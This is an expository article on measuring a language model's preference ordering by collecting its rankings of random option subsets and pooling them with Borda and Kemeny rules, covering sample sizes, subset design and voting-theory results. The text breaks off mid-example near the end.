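# Finding a language model's preference ordering by pooling its rankings of random subsets

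## What does it mean to pool a model's rankings of subsets?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, may give different answers when asked more than once which of two jokes is funnier or which of several tasks it would rather do. It draws each word at random from a set of probabilities, and changes in wording or layout that a person would hardly notice can also affect its answer. One answer is therefore poor evidence of how a model orders a list of options, so researchers pool many answers, which means combining them into one ordering.

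The lists can be about almost anything. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (Yazan, 2026) ordered 32 qualities, such as honesty and pride, that a future update might improve in an AI assistant. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) used 50 jokes and 50 people whom a runaway car might kill, along with city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Both studies showed the model two options at a time. Subset ranking extends this to k options, which the researcher draws from a pool of m and the model puts in order. Most direct evidence on language models comes from pairs or from ranking tasks with a right answer, and those findings may not hold when a model ranks five or ten options by preference.

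"Preference" here means a regular disposition to rank or choose some options above others, with no claim about experience. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) use the word in much the same way in *AI Revealed Preferences*, and they note that this lets them avoid the question of whether AIs are conscious or feel pleasure. Chawla and colleagues say only that a model behaves as if it had preference orderings, and they claim nothing about the mechanism. A LessWrong post, *do llms have stable preferences*, adds that the model may be playing a persona and answering as it predicts that persona would. That may well be true, but the procedure would still measure a regular disposition, though one should then say whose it is. Wang and colleagues also had each model carry out the tasks it chose, so their data count as revealed preferences in the economists' sense. A ranking with no consequences is a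 stated preference, which can differ from a revealed one.

### From the prompt to the collected answers

The options in the pool need similar wording, or the model may rank them by how they are worded. Yazan took the 32 qualities from psychological questionnaires for people, dropped near-duplicates, and rewrote each item so that it implied no direction. For example, "I sometimes regard myself as ineffective or useless" became "regard for self as effective and useful".

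Next the researcher draws k options at random, shuffles them and writes them into a prompt. Shuffling counters position bias, a tendency to rank an option higher or lower because of its place in the list. With two options, the researcher can show both orders, as Yazan did. Five options have 120 possible orders, so the researcher reshuffles them for every prompt instead. Labels should also be randomised, as Chawla and colleagues did, so that a tendency to answer with a particular label does not favour any one item.

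*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) includes a usable example of a ranking prompt. The prompt labels each statement with a four-letter code and tells the model to rank all of them from most to least preferred, without just copying the codes in the order they appear. For longer lists, the model works in several rounds, first picking its top and bottom few and ranking the rest only at the end. The rankings in that study are those of a persona the model speaks for, but most of the wording would also work for asking about the model's own preferences.

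The researcher puts each prompt in a fresh conversation. Otherwise the model's earlier rankings would be in its context, later rankings could echo them, and a hundred answers would provide far less information than a hundred independent ones. The researcher keeps sampling random (Wang and colleagues set "temperature", which controls the randomness, to 1.0), records refusals and garbled replies as such, and repeats the process with a newly drawn and shuffled subset.

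The closest working example is probably *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026), which measures how strongly a text expresses a value such as benevolence. For each value, Kim and colleagues took 10,000 texts, grouped each text with k − 1 sampled others, and had a language model rank the k texts against a definition of the value. They repeated this several times per text and pooled all the rankings into one score for each. They used rankings because direct ratings disagreed badly. When several models scored the same texts from −10 to 10, the sign-flip rate was 48%, compared with 29% for scores that came from rankings. Their method differs from this section's in that the model judges texts instead of reporting what it prefers, and they mostly settled on k = 2. They also pooled the rankings with a utility model, which gives each option a score and derives choice probabilities from the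 scores, while this section uses two older rules from voting theory.

### Four answers and two rules

Take a pool of four options, A, B, C and D, and let k be 3. The pool has four subsets of that size. Suppose that the model ranks each of them once:

- A over B over C
- B over D over C
- A over D over C
- B over A over D

Each answer contains three pairwise placements, for a total of twelve. Every option has appeared three times and every pair twice. These counts are usually called exposure. The win rate of one option over another is the share of answers containing both in which it ranks higher. A and B appeared together twice and each ranked higher once, so the win rate is 1/2. The two answers agree on every other pair.

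| | over A | over B | over D | over C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| B | 1/2 | – | 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| D | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 2/6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The last column is the average of the win rates in each row. Written out, with $p_{ij}$ for the win rate of option i over option j, the Borda score is

$$b_i = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}$$

and for A that comes to (1/2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 5/6. It is the average share of rivals that an option stands above. The rule carries the name of Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French naval engineer, who handed out points by rank. In an answer with three options the top one gets 2 points, the middle one 1 and the last one 0. Adding up the points gives A 5, B 5, D 2 and C 0, and since each option could have earned at most 6 points in its three appearances, dividing by 6 brings back the fractions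 in the table. The division matters as soon as exposures differ, which under random draws they will. Without it an option could collect more points merely by turning up more often.

Chawla and colleagues call this average the Borda count, and Yazan reports the same kind of average as an attribute's "win rate". Yazan's 84.3% for honesty is therefore an average over the 31 other attributes and over four models, and doesn't show how often honesty beat any particular attribute.

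The mathematician John Kemeny proposed the other rule in 1959. It scores whole orderings, whereas Borda's rule scores options one at a time. It measures how far two rankings disagree by their Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs they place in opposite order. For example, A-B-D-C and B-A-D-C are at distance 1, while a list of four and its reverse are at distance 6. An ordering of the whole pool can disagree with a subset ranking only on pairs in that subset. The Kemeny ordering is the one with the smallest total distance to all the subset rankings, which means it contradicts the fewest of the twelve placements.

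Four options allow 24 orderings, but we don't need to try them all. One answer places A above B and another places B above A, so every ordering contradicts at least one placement. A-B-D-C and B-A-D-C each contradict exactly one. Any other ordering reverses a pair on which two answers agree, so it contradicts at least three. There are therefore two Kemeny orderings, which differ only in the order of A and B, and these two options also tie on Borda score.

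The model may prefer A or B despite this tie. If it placed A above B in 80% of such answers over the long run, two independent answers would still disagree about a third of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32).

Pooled answers can also form a majority cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in more than half of the answers. A single ranking can't contain a cycle because it puts the options in a line, and the four answers above don't produce one when pooled. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2025) has an example that does, though it uses the example to explain something else. Of eight ranked answers, three put a over b over c, two put b over c over a, and three put c over a over b. This places a above b in six answers, b above c in five, and c above a in five, so any ordering contradicts the majority on at least one pair. Two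 Kemeny orderings tie (a-b-c and c-a-b, each contradicting 10 of the 24 pairwise comparisons), Borda points put a narrowly first, and instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, picks c.

### Many voters, or one model asked many times

Borda and Kemeny designed their rules for groups of people, and much of the theory around them is about treating voters fairly. Each voter should count equally, no single voter should dictate the result, and ideally nobody should gain by lying, though Borda conceded that his scheme suited only honest men. Arrow's theorem comes from the same tradition. It proves that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of such demands.

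Most of this doesn't apply when all the answers come from one model. The pooled ordering can't violate the rights of an answer such as "B over A over D", and a majority of answers has no special authority. If A ranks above B in 60% of the answers, that percentage estimates how often the model ranks A above B, and a researcher who wants a more precise estimate can collect more answers.

The arithmetic does carry over. *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates* (2019) tested a scheme in which every voter ranks a random subset of the candidates, and found that the pooled result was close to the full Borda result unless there were very few voters. In an election, each voter has a full ranking and the subset rankings are samples of it, so a simulation can check the pooled result against a count of the full ballots. With a model, there are no full ballots to compare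 against. The question is then what the answers are samples of, rather than whether the pooling is fair, and people who pool a model's answers have treated them as samples of at least three different things.

One interpretation is that the model has a single latent ordering, which we can't observe directly, and that its answers reflect this ordering with some noise. If the latent ordering is A-B-D-C, then the answer that put B above A was an error. Condorcet, a contemporary of Borda, thought of votes as error-prone judgments about a truth, and Peyton Young later showed that under a simple model of the errors, the Kemeny ordering is the most likely true ordering. When the correct answers are known, we can test whether pooling helps. Wang, Wang and Huang asked models for ranked answers to such questions, eight times per question, and pooled them with Borda points. For one small model, Qwen-2.5-3B,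 average accuracy over six datasets was 64.72%, compared with 60.13% for a plain majority vote over single answers. We can't test a pooled preference ordering this way because it has no answer key.

For preferences, one can at least test whether the answers look like one ordering plus noise. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short stories about moral violations and asked which was worse. Their lenient test for a single ordering requires at least half of the choices on every pair to follow one fixed order, and their strict test requires nine in ten. The four answers about A, B, C and D would pass the lenient test but fail the strict one because of the pair A and B.

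The target may instead be an average over several orderings. Suppose that half of all conversations follow A-B-D-C and the other half follow B-A-D-C, without error. The long-run win rates are then exactly those in the table, so neither Borda nor Kemeny could distinguish this model from one that has a single ordering and picks between A and B at random. Chawla and colleagues argue that a mixture often describes language models better. In their account, each comparison draws one of several latent orderings and follows it with some noise. They also point out that a user receives one sampled response, not the average. This matters little if the orderings differ only in how they rank A and B. But the eight answers with the cycle are exactly what three coherent orderings would give in proportions of 3, 2 and 3, and any single ordering would then misdescribe most of the conversations.

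Finally, a researcher may want to average over prompts so that the result does not depend on one phrasing. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a protocol that compares 16 values in pairs, under five question templates, and merges the results into one stated ranking. However, the average may not match the model's ranking under any single prompt. Wasson and colleagues averaged twelve sets of choices for each model, from six levels of severity and two presentation orders. The averaged choices gave an ordering without cycles for four of the five models, and these four orderings were nearly the same. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ordering matched none of the orderings from the separate sets. Gemini's averaged choices fitted a mixture of orderings, although none of its twelve sets did so alone.

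Subset rankings always involve some averaging of this sort, even when the wording of the question never changes, because each draw makes a new prompt with different options in a different order. In the earlier example, A ranked above B when C was the third option, but below B when D was. The reversal may be a slip, a sign of a second preference ordering, or an effect of the listing order. D's presence may also have changed how the model ranked A against B, which would violate the condition voting theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. With pairs, Wasson and colleagues could read the choice probability for each prompt directly off the first token (unit of text) that the model would produce, so they could examine the prompts separately before averaging. A ranking of several options runs over many tokens. To examine prompts separately by sampling, a researcher has to give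 the model the identical prompt repeatedly, which a design that uses a new draw for every question never does.

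## Why rank subsets, how large should they be, and how many are needed?

Rankings of random subsets are harder to analyze than pairwise choices, but the main reason to use them is that comparing every pair takes many model calls. A pool of m options has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, or 190 for 20 options and 4,950 for 100, and one answer per pair is rarely enough. Chawla and colleagues asked the model about every pair in both orders and several wordings, and sampled repeatedly each time. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) compared seven graded versions of an outcome with 30 reference outcomes, 20 times per pair. It did this for 100 such sets of outcomes, which took about 420,000 calls to each model.

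At the other extreme, the researcher can show the model the whole list (k = m) and ask for one ranking. One call then orders every pair, but models do this badly when the list is long. *Beyond Sampling*, by Do, Han and colleagues, found that such prompts still produce inconsistent orders and that sampling more answers does not by itself stabilise them. In *JointRank*, Dedov (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini rank 1,000 randomly ordered text passages by relevance to a search query. One call with all the passages scored 57.68 on nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 here and is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top of the first ten. When the model ranked overlapping blocks of 100 passages separately and Dedov pooled the rankings, the score was 70.88. Twenty jokes are much easier to take in than 1,000 passages, so for a small pool of short options, ranking the whole list, reshuffled for every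 call, may work well enough.

The choice of format can also change the answers. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) points out that a fully rational actor would reveal the same preferences by choosing from pairs as by ordering the full set, but that people and language models are very unlikely to do so in practice. Even the response format can matter. In *do llms have stable preferences*, the same pairs of tasks produced clearly different ratings for some tasks depending on whether the model answered in free text or in a fixed data format, partly because it could refuse in free text. Moving from pairs to subsets of five saves money, but the researcher may then be measuring slightly different behaviour.

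### What one ranking is worth

A ranking of k options contains k(k − 1)/2 pairwise placements, so a ranking of five contains ten. These placements constrain one another, so they don't amount to ten separate answers. If the model puts B above A and A above D, it has also put B above D. A ranking of five has only 120 possible outcomes, compared with 1,024 for ten separate pairwise choices. The placements can also share mistakes, because if the model misreads one option, it may misplace that option against all four of the others.

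Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, provide a way to put a number on this. They assume the Plackett–Luce model, a utility model in which each option i has a score $\theta_i$ and the ranking builds up from the top. Option i takes first place in a subset S with probability

$$\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{\theta_j}}$$

and the same formula then picks second place from the options that remain, and so on. With two options this becomes the Bradley–Terry model, a common choice in pairwise studies. It follows from one of their bounds that a ranking of k nearly tied options carries as much information about the scores as $2(k - H_k)$ independent pairwise choices, where $H_k = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/k$.

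| Options in the ranking | Pairwise placements | Worth in independent pairs | Worth per option shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.4 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 45 | 14.1 | 1.41 |
| 20 | 190 | 32.8 | 1.64 |

Two hundred rankings of five contain 2,000 placements but are worth only about 1,090 independent pairs, which is still more than five times what 200 pairwise questions would provide. The last column matters when the options are long, because the cost of a prompt then depends mainly on how many options it contains. Going from two options to five more than doubles the information per option shown, but going from five to twenty raises it by only another half.

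Counting all ten placements as independent has little effect on the ordering but makes the error bars too narrow. Hajek and colleagues prove that a method which splits each ranking into all its pairs and treats them as independent needs at most a constant factor more data than one that treats the rankings correctly. Keeping only pairs with no option in common would fix the error bars, because those pairs are independent under the model, but a ranking of five yields only two of them. Resampling whole answers instead of single placements avoids the problem without discarding data.

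### How often each option and each pair appears

In a random subset of size k, a given option appears with probability k/m, and a given pair appears together with probability k(k − 1)/(m(m − 1)). Over N rankings, the average exposures are therefore

$$\text{per option: } \frac{Nk}{m} \qquad\qquad \text{per pair: } \frac{Nk(k-1)}{m(m-1)}$$

With 20 options, subsets of five and 200 rankings, each option appears 50 times and each pair about 10.5 times. Each ranking compares a given pair at most once, so that pair's comparisons are independent as long as the rankings are.

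Ten or eleven observations are plenty for two options that are far apart. If the model places A above B 90% of the time, then 11 answers will give B the majority in only about three studies out of 10,000. If it places A above B 60% of the time, B gets the majority in about one study out of four. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p estimated from n observations is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

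which is 30 percentage points for a 60–40 pair at this exposure. A measured win rate of 60% would then be compatible with anything from 30% to 90%.

Reducing the margin to ten points takes about 96 observations per pair (taking p as 1/2, where the margin is widest). In this design, each extra observation per pair requires 19 rankings, so 96 would take 1,824 rankings, compared with 18,240 calls if the model were asked about one pair at a time. Even 96 is a minimum, because when the true win rate is 60%, the measured rate falls below 60% in about half of all studies, and the margin then includes 50%. To have a four-in-five chance of showing that A is ahead, a researcher needs about 194 observations per pair, or nearly 3,700 rankings.

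Sorting the whole pool takes less data because each option's Borda score also uses its placements against all the other options. In the example, each score draws on 50 answers and 200 placements. Among nearly tied options, the standard error is about 0.05 for a score and about 0.07 for the difference between two scores. Options that score 0.8 and 0.5 are therefore clearly separated, while options that score 0.55 and 0.50 could easily swap places if the procedure were repeated. Suppose that A, which has a 60–40 edge over B, also does correspondingly better than B against the other 18 options, as a utility model implies. If the whole pool is closely matched, the Borda scores will then put A and B in the right order about nine times out of ten, compared with three out of four for the direct comparisons alone. The improvement depends on this assumption, which may not hold for the model's preferences.

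Hajek and colleagues also work out how the total number of showings, Nk, must grow with the pool size, m. For the scores to be reliable, it must grow at least in proportion to m, however the subsets are chosen. With random subsets, growth in proportion to m log m is enough if the Plackett–Luce model holds and the scores stay within a fixed range. Going from 20 options to 40 multiplies m log m by about 2.5 but the number of pairs by 4.1, so a researcher who wants scores can let each pair appear together less often as the pool grows. For example, 400 rankings of five from a pool of 40 would still show each option 50 times, although each pair would appear together only about five times.

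These results describe how the number of rankings needed grows, but they don't establish that 200 rankings are enough for 20 options. Rules of thumb from other fields don't settle it either. Simulations in *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates* suggest that a couple of hundred voters usually suffice, but they tested whether the winner's score came close to the best possible, which is easier than getting a whole ordering right. *From Perception to Punchline* (2025) reports a market research guideline that each respondent should complete between 3m/k and 5m/k tasks. For 20 options shown five at a time, that means 12 to 20 tasks, with each option appearing three to five times. Surveys usually combine many respondents, so this is a poor guide to how many rankings to collect from a single model.

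### Which subsets to draw

The exposure formulas give averages, and the actual counts vary because the subsets are drawn at random. In the example, most options will appear between 38 and 62 times. The number of times two options appear together has a standard deviation of about 3, and on average one of the 190 pairs will appear together three times or fewer.

A balanced incomplete block design removes this variation. It is a fixed list of subsets in which every option appears equally often (r times) and every pair appears together equally often (λ times). The four subsets of A, B, C and D in the earlier example form such a design, with r = 3 and λ = 2. Counting all appearances in two ways gives mr = Nk, and counting the pairs that include one option gives λ(m − 1) = r(k − 1). For 20 options in subsets of five, N must therefore be a multiple of 76, so a researcher would choose 228 rankings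 instead of 200, and every pair would appear together exactly 12 times. For some combinations of m and k, no balanced design exists, and for others one is hard to construct.

An easier compromise is what Dedov calls an equi-replicate design. The researcher shuffles the 20 options, cuts the shuffled list into four groups of five, and repeats this 50 times, so every option appears exactly 50 times. The number of times each pair appears together remains almost as uneven, with its standard deviation falling only from about 3.2 to 2.9.

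Dedov tested how much the design matters by simulating a ranker that never makes mistakes. With 100 options and 20 blocks of ten, random blocks scored 0.62 on nDCG@10 (now on a scale from 0 to 1), equi-replicate blocks scored 0.75, and a more balanced design, which arranges the options in a ten-by-ten grid and uses the rows and columns as blocks, scored 0.76. The gap between random and equi-replicate blocks is large, but each option appeared only twice on average, so random drawing leaves out about 12 of the 100 options. With 50 showings per option the gap should be far smaller, but equi-replicate blocks require no extra rankings, so there is little reason not to use them.

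The pooling method made an even bigger difference in this simulation. On the grid design, PageRank, which gives more credit for beating a strong option, scored 0.76. Average win rates, which are close to Borda scores, reached 0.68, and a Bradley–Terry fit scored 0.06. Dedov attributes the last result to the Bradley–Terry model's need for a strongly connected set of comparisons, in which a chain of wins leads from any option to any other. An option that never loses breaks this condition, and its best-fitting score is infinite. Repeated answers from a real language model contain enough reversals to make this less likely, but it can still happen to an option that the language model always ranks first.

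In any design, the subsets must overlap enough to connect the whole pool. Two options are connected if they appear in the same subset, or if a chain of options that share subsets links them. If the pool splits into two groups with no subset containing options from both, the rankings cannot place one group relative to the other, and Hajek and colleagues' lower bound on the error becomes infinite. Each subset of k options after the first can add at most k − 1 new ones, so connecting 20 options in subsets of five takes at least five rankings. With 200 random subsets, connection is practically certain. Connection is necessary for a full ordering but does not guarantee one. For example, the answers "A over B" and "A over C" connect all three options but do not show whether B or C comes first. To guarantee a full ordering in advance, every pair must appear together in at least one subset, and even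 then the answers must not contradict each other.

Overlapping subsets can still fail to connect a pool, as an experiment with human participants shows. Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, asked people about sets of five countries, films or paintings, taken from pools of 36 with known true rankings. They overlapped the sets so that options from different sets could be compared. However, their formula picks options exactly six places apart in the true ranking, which splits the pool into six groups of six, and options from different groups never appear in the same set. Pooling could still work because every set ran from high to low in the true ranking, so the true first place in a set always belonged to an option from the top third of the pool. Spacing out the subsets like this requires knowing the true ranking, so it can't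 be done when the ranking is what you are trying to find.

### Choosing the subset size

If the model ranked long lists as accurately as short ones, larger subsets would always be better. With an errorless ranker, Dedov found that the size of the subsets mattered more than their number, because the number of pairs each ranking puts in order grows with the square of the subset's size.

With a real model, the advantage largely disappeared. Dedov had GPT-4.1-mini rank documents from eight collections, using 20 calls per query and blocks of either 10 or 20. The larger blocks produced more than four times as many placements, but their average score was 49.93, compared with 51.40 for the smaller ones. Larger blocks did better on five of the eight collections, though only barely on one, and a single collection accounts for nearly all of the difference in averages. The results are therefore weak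 evidence that larger blocks do harm, but the extra placements didn't help much. The model was judging the relevance of whole documents, so larger subsets may still be worthwhile when the options are a few words each.

More repetition didn't reliably help either. When Dedov put each of the 1,000 passages into two, three or four blocks of 100, the scores were 68.65, 70.88 and 69.25. Dedov thinks the plateau reflects how well the model can rank 100 passages at once. That seems plausible, and it would apply to preferences too, because collecting more answers doesn't average out mistakes that recur in every answer.

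Advice for human respondents is usually to rank about five options at a time. Hosseini and colleagues tried sets of four to six options and found that larger sets generally helped recover the true ranking but were more taxing for participants. *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (2025) gives sets of three to six options, drawn from pools of 20 to 100, as typical for best–worst scaling, in which the respondent names only the best and worst options. Language models don't get tired, so these limits don't apply directly to them.

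Best–worst scaling works with models, and it may suit long options that are hard to rank in full. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) notes that naming the best and worst of four texts determines the order of five of the six pairs. With five options, it determines the order of seven of the ten pairs.

For short options, subsets of five are a reasonable starting point. They capture much of the available gain per option shown, and the list is short enough that the model is unlikely to lose track. A researcher can check this choice by running a small pilot with subsets of three, five and ten. If the model's relative placement of two options doesn't depend on what else is in the list, win rates from the three sizes should agree apart from sampling error.

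The best subset size also depends partly on the pooling rule. *Comparing Election Methods* finds that subsets of just two options approximate the Borda result fairly well, whereas Minimax, which scores each option by its worst head-to-head result, needs larger subsets.

### What researchers do in practice

*Do LLMs have desires?* calls paired choice the standard experiment for eliciting a language model's preferences, and Anthropic used it in the Claude 4 system card to compare tasks. In a widely used version from *Utility Engineering* (2025), the model reads two descriptions of the state of the world and answers only "A" or "B" to say which it would prefer.

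The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* builds on that method. It ranks prominent people, companies and countries by how models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 choose between them. The Center asks, for example, which of two people the model trusts more to do the right thing. It asks about every pair once in each order, and the model gives a brief reason before choosing. The Center discards refusals and unreadable replies, then uses a Bradley–Terry fit to turn the wins into scores on the Elo scale used in chess, where a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one.

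Two replies per pair are weak evidence about that pair. Leaving position bias aside, a 60–40 preference would produce two wins for the favourite 36% of the time, and a 90–10 preference 81% of the time. The dashboard adds some replies by using between two and four different questions for each kind of entity, but its rankings still depend mostly on the fitted model combining results across many rivals. For a pool of 20, this design would take 380 calls per question. The 200 rankings of five would take about half as many calls and provide nearly three times as much information, if the model ranks five options as reliably as it chooses between two. The pairwise design gives more control, because each pair appears in both orders equally often and no third option can influence the choice.

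No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to elicit a model's own preferences by having it rank random subsets. Kim and colleagues' work and *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* are still the closest. The advice here on subset size and number of rankings therefore combines general statistics with results from other tasks, and only a pilot can show whether it suits a particular model and pool.

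Pairwise studies also suggest a way to handle close calls. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) collected 20,000 film comparisons from each of eight models and, in later phases, concentrated on films with similar scores at that point. A researcher using subset rankings could similarly start with 200 random subsets, then draw more that all contain a particular close pair. About 85 extra rankings would bring that pair to 96 observations, whereas random drawing would need about 1,600 extra. Keeping to subsets of five is safer than switching to pairs at this stage, because the change of format might itself shift the answer. The two items in the close pair will then have appeared far more often than the others, so the researcher has to pool win rates rather than raw points.

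## Does Borda scoring of random subsets recover the full Borda ordering?

On average it does, provided that each answer is a full ranking of the pool from which the options outside the subset have simply dropped out. The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose that the model's answer follows some full ranking of the m options, and consider the option in position p, which has m − p options below it. A random subset containing this option also contains k − 1 of its m − 1 rivals. Every rival is equally likely to be among them, so each turns up with probability (k − 1)/(m − 1). On average, the option therefore beats

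$$\frac{(k-1)(m-p)}{m-1}$$

rivals in the subset. Dividing by the k − 1 rivals that it meets there gives (m − p)/(m − 1). That is the share of all its rivals that it stands above in the full ranking, which is its full Borda score. The subset size has cancelled out.

An option in sixth place out of 20 ranks above 14 of the other 19, a share of 0.74. In random subsets of five, it ranks above an average of 2.95 of the other four, which is also a share of 0.74. Individual rankings vary a lot around that average. The option comes first in about a quarter of the subsets that contain it and last in about one in 775.

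The argument also holds if the model follows different orderings in different conversations. An option's expected share is then the average of its Borda scores in those orderings, weighted by how often the model follows each. Subset scoring thus has the same expected result as collecting full rankings in fresh conversations and scoring those. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many repetitions, but a single study can still get the order wrong.

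This argument assumes that each subset answer is a full ranking restricted to that subset. Adding or removing options must not change how the model orders the others, and the subset must not influence which full ranking the model follows. A language model may not meet these conditions, though voters with a full ranking in mind meet them almost by definition.

*On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) drops this assumption and lets every subset have its own distribution of rankings, unrelated to the others. An option's total is still an unbiased estimate, up to scale, of its average points over all subsets of the chosen size that contain it. However, that average depends on the size chosen. Subsets of three and subsets of five could have different correct orders, and neither need match the Borda ordering of any set of full rankings.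 Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a "true" ranking is ambiguous in this setting and that their definition is one of several possible choices.

They also work out how far apart the scores must be to identify a top group, such as the best five of 20. The gap between the last option in the group and the first one outside it must exceed a multiple of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log m}{\text{showings per option}}}$$

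so halving the gap that a study can detect takes four times as many showings. Below a certain smaller gap, every possible method fails at least one time in seven in the worst case.

### Other ways of giving out points

Borda points aren't the only way to score a subset ranking. In *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates*, Matthias Bentert and Piotr Skowron analyse a general algorithm that gives $\alpha_i$ points to the candidate in place i of each subset ranking. The algorithm adds up each candidate's points, divides by the number of voters who ranked that candidate, and multiplies by the total number of voters. Points of k − 1, k − 2 and so on down to 0 give Borda scoring. For any other points, Bentert and Skowron derive the scoring rule for full rankings that the algorithm estimates. A candidate in position p of a full ranking receives, on average,

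$$\lambda(p) = \frac{1}{\binom{m-1}{k-1}} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \binom{p-1}{i-1}\binom{m-p}{k-i}$$

points. To land in place i, the candidate must meet i − 1 of the p − 1 candidates above it and k − i of the m − p below it. The two binomial coefficients count the ways for this to happen, and the fraction in front turns the count into a probability.

The formula shows what a researcher is estimating when the model names only its favourite, or only its best and worst options. For subsets of five from a pool of 20, the average points are:

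| Position in the full ranking | Borda points (from 1 down to 0) | Favourite only (1 point) | Best minus worst (+1 and −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 0.26 | 0.00 | −0.26 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

All three columns fall from top to bottom, so the three schemes agree in the long run if the model has one ordering. Chen and colleagues prove that they also agree under the Plackett–Luce model. They can disagree when the model follows several orderings. For example, an option that is first in half of the full rankings and last in the other half has a Borda score of 0.50, slightly below the 0.53 of an option that is always tenth. But if the model names only favourites, the option that is first half the time scores 0.50 and the one that is always tenth scores 0.05.

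Best-minus-worst scores separate options better at the top of the ordering than in the middle. They fall by 0.21 between first and second place but by only 0.04 between tenth and eleventh, whereas Borda points rescaled to the same range fall by 0.105 at every step. A researcher who uses best–worst scaling for long options will therefore need more data to sort the middle of the pool.

With pairs, no such choice exists. If the winner gets $\alpha_1$ points and the loser $\alpha_2$, the formula reduces to

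$$\lambda(p) = \alpha_2 + (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)\frac{m-p}{m-1}$$

which is the Borda score, stretched and shifted. Stretching and shifting don't affect the order, so as long as winning earns more than losing, Borda is the only positional rule that this algorithm can estimate from pairs. A pairwise answer records only whether an option stands above one rival. Averaged over random rivals, that can depend only on how many rivals stand below the option, which is the Borda count.

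### How large the errors are

Bentert and Skowron also bound the chance that an estimated score misses its target by more than a fraction ε. If s is the candidate's expected total over all n voters, the chance is at most

$$2\exp\left(-\frac{\varepsilon^2 k s}{6 m \alpha_1}\right)$$

This bound holds for any set of preferences, but that generality makes it very loose. In the running example of 200 rankings of five from a pool of 20, for an option with a Borda score of 0.5, the bound on the probability of an error of 20% or more is about 1.7, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Getting the bound down to 5% would take about 4,400 rankings, but based on the standard error of 0.05 for closely matched options, about 200 would be enough. Bentert and Skowron's example is unreliable. They report that 72,000 voters comparing one pair each would estimate a winner's score among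 21 candidates to within 1%, with a failure chance below one in 1,000, but their printed bound requires about 9.6 million voters.

Their simulations are more informative. They used 50 candidates, subsets of two, five or eight, and between 10 and 1,000 voters, with 500 simulated elections for each combination. They drew the voters' preferences in four ways:

- every ranking equally likely
- voters and candidates placed on a line, with each voter preferring the nearest candidates
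- random "single-peaked" rankings, which also fit a left-to-right order of the candidates
- a mixture of three reference orderings, each with random noise

They compared random subsets with asking every voter to list their top k candidates from the full list. Random subsets did much better for voters on a line and for the mixture, while top-k lists did better for the other two. Of the four, the mixture is closest to a language model that follows several latent orderings with some noise, so the result favours random subsets for this purpose.

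However, the simulations measured only the winner's score, and when each voter is equally likely to give any ranking, every candidate scores close to average. With 200 such voters, a winner picked at random would get about 91% of the best score.

Top-k lists never show how the remaining options compare, and collecting more lists doesn't fix this. With 20 candidates and top-five lists, Bentert and Skowron's formula guarantees only that the winner has at least 28% of the best Borda score. The same limit applies when a researcher shows the model the whole pool and asks for its five favourites.

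### Why subsets can't show what the model ranks first most often

A researcher may care less about Borda scores than about the plurality winner, the option the model most often puts first among all the options. Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024), in *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes*, prove that subset rankings can't determine the plurality winner, even with unlimited data.

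Halpern and colleagues suppose that a researcher can learn the exact distribution of rankings for any subset of size t, as if after infinitely many answers, and can process this information in any way. The positional rules that the researcher can then compute are exactly those that Bentert and Skowron's formula produces. For every other positional rule, there are cases in which no method finds the winner with probability above 1/m, which is no better than picking at random. Plurality is one of these other rules for every t smaller than m. Halpern and colleagues prove the same for instant-runoff voting, which isn't a positional rule but relies on counts of first places.

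Their construction is easiest to follow with three options, x, y and z, and unlimited pairwise data. Suppose one model gives the ranking x-y-z half of the time and z-y-x the other half. The two rankings are each other's reverse, so every pair splits 50–50. Swapping x and y gives a second model, which produces y-x-z and z-x-y equally often, and every pair again splits 50–50. The first model puts x first half of the time, but the second never does. Pairwise answers are distributed identically for both models, so they can't show how often x comes first.

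That alone doesn't make it impossible to name a winner. In both models z comes first half of the time, which ties it for the lead, so a researcher who always answered "z" would be right about both. Halpern and colleagues close this loophole by mixing relabelled copies of the two models. For three options, the mixture contains four rankings, each a quarter of the time:

- x over y over z
- x over z over y
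- y over z over x
- z over y over x

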